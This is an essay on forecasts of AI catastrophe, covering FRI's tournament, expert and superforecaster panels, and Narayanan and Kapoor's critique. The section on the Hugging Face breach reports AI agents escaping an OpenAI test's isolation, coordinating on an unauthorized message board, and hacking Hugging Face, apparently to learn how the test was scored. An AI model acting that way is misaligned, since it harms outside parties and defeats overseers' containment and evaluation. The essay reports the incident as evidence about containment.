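Many of the skeptics thought even their own forecasts of AI catastrophe were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance. Karger similarly suggests that superforecasters and experts might agree on many policies, such as making AI developers liable for harm, even if they never agree on the probabilities.

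### How often other rivals change their minds

The participants in FRI's study may not have been unusually stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, and 24% reported no change. The other 41% said it was complicated. Some in this last group had learned when each side's theory holds, and one objected that scientists' priors are irrelevant to science.

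These figures probably overstate the success of such projects, because everyone surveyed had completed one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* finds that the most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. Rival scientists can often test their predictions in a joint experiment, but nobody can run one to test forecasts of extinction by 2100. It isn't surprising, then, that the two sides in FRI's study came to understand each other without agreeing.

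### Questions that might change a forecaster's mind

FRI also tried to find better short-run questions by interviewing people individually. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would significantly change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecasts.

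The study compared the scores of 13 of these questions with those of 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The score is the amount a forecaster expects to learn from the answer, as a percentage of what they would learn by finding out whether AI causes extinction by 2100. Even if an event would completely change a forecaster's mind, a question about it scores low if they think it almost certainly won't happen. The table gives some of the highest scores from each source.

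| Question | Source | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI deprives many people in a country of basic rights or access, such as their assets or votes, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success at "superalignment", or aligning AI much smarter than humans | Platforms | 0.28% |
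| AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones on forecasting platforms. Nearly half of the popular questions were about how fast AI was advancing, compared with about a third of those from the interviews. Forecasters on these platforms may therefore be spending much of their time on questions that would hardly change a skeptic's view of the risk.

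McCaslin and colleagues also found weak evidence that superforecasters and experts value different questions. Both groups found questions about concrete harm informative, but the experts gave more weight to questions about whether developers had aligned AI. The samples were small, and since all the experts were highly concerned about AI risk and all the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, the difference may come from their views on risk rather than their professions.

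The best question scored only 6.34%, and it was about whether AI had already killed large numbers of people. A skeptic who waits for that evidence will get it too late to prevent those deaths.

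## What events since 2022 show about the reference classes

Nobody can yet score the tournament's forecasts for 2100, but 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The answers show which group better predicted how fast AI would improve, but not which was right about the danger.

### The first 38 answers

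Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary) between the tournament's most and least accurate groups. If scores follow a bell curve, this is the gap between an average participant and one at the 57th percentile, and it could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

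Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes. QuALITY tests how well a system answers questions about long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
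| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Each ratio measures how strongly a result favors the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The four results aren't independent, because better language models probably explain most of the progress on all of them, so multiplying the ratios to get about 65 to 1 would greatly overstate the evidence. Together, the results are perhaps not much stronger evidence than one result alone, at 2 or 4 to 1.

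The experts may also have done better on AI simply because they expected faster technical change in general. They expected more change in climate technology too, and their forecasts there were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

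Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Both rules are outside views, so this result supports using the outside view on questions with a usable record. Neither rule helps with forecasting extinction, because "no change" gives a forecast of zero and there is no trend to extend.

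FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found near-zero correlations between accuracy and beliefs about the various risks, none statistically significant. A weak link could still exist, because with at most 169 participants a correlation below about 0.15 would be hard to distinguish from chance, and a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. But these results don't show that better forecasters were either more or less worried.

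### What fast progress changes

These results weaken the argument that recent AI progress was another round of hype. A forecaster who lowered the chance of AGI because earlier predictions had failed should now raise it. How much this should change their forecast of extinction depends on how much their doubts about AGI had lowered it.

For the superforecasters, the answer seems to be not much. They already gave a 74.8% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100. If all the extinction risk they saw in AI depended on AGI, their 0.38% implies a risk of about 0.51% once AGI exists:

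0.38% / 0.748 ≈ 0.51%

So even certainty that AGI was coming would raise their forecast only to 0.51%, about a sixth of the experts' 3%. This estimate is rough, because it treats medians as one person's beliefs and ignores the extra years of danger if AGI comes early. But to get from 0.51% to 3%, a forecaster has to change their mind about what AGI would do, and scores on mathematics tests contain little information about that.

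### Forecasts made since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Panelists make their forecasts more quickly than the tournament's participants did. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

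The panel's experts have continued to underestimate AI on at least one test. In late 2025 their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them. The improvement is therefore smaller than the percentages make it look, but GPT-5.2 still reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

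The survey also asked about METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to the figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), more than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so this benchmark may soon stop being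 useful for checking forecasts.

Forecasters don't always guess too low. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts. In the late 2025 survey, experts still tended to predict more progress where the groups disagreed. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. In the tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts. The tournament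 and the later survey used different people and definitions, so comparing them can't show exactly how far anyone's forecasts moved.

One of the panel's questions comes close to asking for a reference class. It uses the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. The table gives the average probabilities from the spring 2026 survey for AI's level in 2040.

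| AI's impact by 2040 is comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity (level 8) | 35% | 34% |
| Agriculture (level 9) | 24% | 23% |
| The rise of humans (level 10) | 11% | 8.5% |

Superforecasters and experts give almost the same answers. Among people who had also answered in summer 2025, superforecasters raised the level they expected from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them. Superforecasters most often rated the level of credit cards as most likely in 2025 and that of electricity in 2026.

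They may still disagree about the danger, because the scale ranks technologies by how much they changed society, and electricity and agriculture changed it greatly without threatening to end it. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as the rise of humans might be thinking of the extinction of the megafauna or of the development of writing and cities.

### Risk if progress is slow or rapid

In the survey of May and June 2026, the panel's experts forecast risk directly, using the tournament's definition of catastrophe. They gave forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table compares their median forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), with those from the tournament.

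| Median forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 2022 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 2022 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

When the panel's experts imagine slow progress, their forecasts for 2100 resemble those of the tournament's superforecasters, and when they imagine rapid progress, their forecasts resemble those of its AI experts. But the 2022 dispute doesn't seem to have been about speed, because the tournament's two groups expected similar benchmark scores for 2030, and superforecasters still gave low forecasts when FRI told them to assume AGI. People may also exaggerate the difference between two contrasting scenarios when they answer for one right after the other.

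Still, the experts clearly think the speed of progress affects the danger. Forecasters on both sides wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. So benchmark results should affect a forecast of catastrophe somewhat, by making the rapid world more likely. Suppose only these two worlds are possible, and an expert raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%. The forecast for 2100 rises from 3.6% to 5.2%:

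0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%

Doubling the chance of rapid progress raises the risk by less than half. The 10% comes from the experts' judgment of what such AI would do, and no benchmark has tested that judgment.

Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Both superforecasters and experts evidently expect AI to have serious accidents, as other powerful technologies do. But an event that killed 10% of humanity would kill about 16 million times as many people as one that killed 50, and the panel disagreed about how likely AI was to cause one that large. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules first.

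A little evidence supports that expectation. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This shows that a government can act quickly against a particular model, but it acted after the models' release, when a dangerous model might already have done its damage.

### The breach at Hugging Face

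Many low forecasts in the tournament assumed that people would keep AI under control. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test was scored.

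The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that agents from its own test were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

This is evidence against the assumption that developers can reliably contain the AI they are testing. It is also relevant to Team 337's hope that some AIs would act as a check on others. About 500 agents didn't join the attack, but that doesn't show that AIs would stop each other's attacks.

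The breach also bears on the crux from FRI's 2023 follow-up study about whether testers would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The skeptics had given that about a 1% chance and said it would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. METR's findings about the breach fall short of that, but a skeptic should now think it more likely. For the forecasts to average out to 0.1%, a skeptic who doesn't get this finding must drop to about 0.09%. If the breach raised the chance of the finding from 1% to 20% (an invented figure), the new forecast would be:

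0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.09% ≈ 0.27%

That nearly triples the skeptic's forecast, but it is still more than 70 times lower than the concerned group's 20%.

The breach is almost useless as a reference class for mass death. From one escape that didn't lead to a catastrophe, the rule of succession would give a one-in-three chance that the next escape kills 10% of humanity, which nobody believes. Even a long list of escapes would mainly help forecasters estimate how often AI gets out. They would still need to know how an escaped AI could kill hundreds of millions of people and whether anyone could stop it, and the agents at Hugging Face didn't attempt anything like that.

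### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about the limits of AI, think governments should ignore all such numbers. They first published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024. They reissued it in October 2026 on their site, AI as Normal Technology, with a preface stating that the estimates had become no more rigorous in the meantime. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

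1. No past events are similar enough to extinction from AI to supply a base rate.
2. Nobody has a validated causal model from which to calculate the probability.
3. A forecaster's track record can't show skill at estimating such a risk.
4. A government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to them, and a number with no sound basis can't do that.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in their essay that probabilities of extinction from AI shouldn't guide policy. They don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and the essay welcomes forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

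Narayanan and Kapoor use the tournament as their essay's main example and call it the best exercise of its kind. The middle half of forecasts for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12% among AI experts and from almost zero to 1% among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor take this spread, which remained after months of debate, as a sign that the forecasters were guessing.

### Whether the past has anything to offer

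The reference classes that forecasters have proposed mostly support the claim about base rates. Estimates based on threatening inventions vary tenfold depending on how one counts the inventions, and estimates based on the megafauna vary even more. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with car insurance, where they suggest that using a different set of past accidents might change an estimate by 20%.

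They go too far in writing that we can learn nothing from the proposed classes about the possibility of losing control of a superintelligent AI. They also say that similarity is a matter of degree, and by that standard what happened with the agents at Hugging Face is a past case of losing control, though of much less capable AI. Researchers can count such cases and see whether they become more common as AI improves. Only the forecast's step from lost control to mass death has no useful precedent.

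*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that many serious risks, including nuclear escalation, lack a clear reference class, and people still have to judge them. Its example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on February 11, while news reports disagreed about whether Russia would invade. The invasion began on February 24.

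The example shows that forecasts can be useful without an obvious base rate. But countries have invaded their neighbors many times, troops were visibly gathering, and the outcome was known within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this example and still reject forecasts of extinction by 2100.

### Whether anyone has a causal model

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that asteroids are an exception. Scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones should occur. They can also use nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains that even years without a large impact provide data about the impact rate, and that with enough data, people who started with different assumptions reach about the same estimate. It says such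 agreement is unlikely when people start from different models of what AI is.

There are causal models for AI, such as Carlsmith's six premises, but it seems right that nobody has validated one. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' trend forecasts into a model of when transformative AI would arrive, it produced a far higher probability than they had given directly. Either the model or the forecasters had to be badly wrong, and there was no way to tell which.

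Deep uncertainty doesn't automatically favor the skeptics' view that the risk is small. Grossi (2025) thinks such uncertainty affects any estimate of AI doom, partly because we may not have thought of all the possibilities. Yet he argues that someone with no reason to favor one outcome over another should arrive at a higher probability than one might first suggest. Starting from indifference is itself questionable, though, as the rule of succession shows when the record is short.

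### Whether anyone can check forecasters' skill

The essay gives two reasons why a good record wouldn't show skill at forecasting extinction, one of which is that skill may not carry over from other subjects. We wouldn't believe someone who said aliens would land within a year, even if they were excellent at predicting elections. FRI's accuracy study supports this, since good short-run forecasters did not share a particular view of the long-run risks.

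The same study found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate in the tournament, and that experts gave much higher probabilities to the AI results that happened. This undermines a concession in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They say that if we trust any forecasts of AI catastrophe, we should prefer the superforecasters', because research has found that specialists forecast less well.

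The other reason is mathematical. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events. They compare forecaster F, who always gives an event's true probability, with forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they calculate that each forecaster would have to make about 100 million forecasts before we could be 95% sure of F getting the higher score under the logarithmic rule, a standard scoring formula. Under the Brier score, another common formula, each would have to make about a trillion.

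That conclusion depends on how they set up the test. F and G answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If all those questions had true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would do. For extremely rare events, the test is easier still. Imagine that G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them happens, but if 1% had been right, the chance of that would be only about 5%:

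0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Researchers could find out whether someone overestimates rare events by asking them enough questions about such events, but the tournament had only 38 resolved questions of all kinds. AI forecasting systems could answer far more. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that these systems were probably about as good as skilled people on its benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Developers can also test them on past events by giving them only information from before those events, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

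Even then, the skill might not carry over to forecasting extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that when FRI tested AI forecasters on conditional questions, about what would happen if something else happened first, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Questions about extinction given AGI are also conditional, and nobody will ever score them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the more modest proposal of holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and tracking who gets them right. That would help people decide whom to believe about AI progress.

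Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts are too high. They say that the forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism community, which worries about AI, and that scoring rules penalize a forecast of zero so heavily that people forecast higher to be safe. Neither reason explains much about the tournament's superforecasters, because few of them had ties to effective altruism and nobody was going to score their forecasts for 2100 against the outcome.

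### Policy with and without numbers

Karger argues that the tournament is useful even if its forecasts are inaccurate. He told Rodriguez and Harris that people who debate AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large they think it is. Once forecasts are published, people can say they are much more or less worried than the experts and explain what they think the experts missed. He accepts that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that both groups may be wrong.

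He compares this with inflation, for which economists have surveyed forecasters regularly since the 1960s. The comparison supports using forecasts to track how beliefs change. It gives governments less reason to rely on the forecasts, because inflation forecasts can be checked against actual inflation, and forecasters who are always wrong lose their credibility.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make claims that require judging probability, such as that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One commenter on the essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They could answer that a person can judge whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing its size, but they would need evidence about AI for that too. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter wanted those policies to work if the risk is high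 as well.

They have a stronger case about who bears the burden of proof. A government that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models should give them a better reason than the median of a survey whose forecasts ranged from nearly zero to above 12%. But it could give other reasons, such as a model's test performance or a breach like the one at Hugging Face, and use the forecasts only to show that informed people disagree.

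The Metaculus reply includes an example that unintentionally supports Karger's point. In the example, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the starting forecast. Nobody could have spotted the mistake if the person had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that an attack would make them "more concerned".
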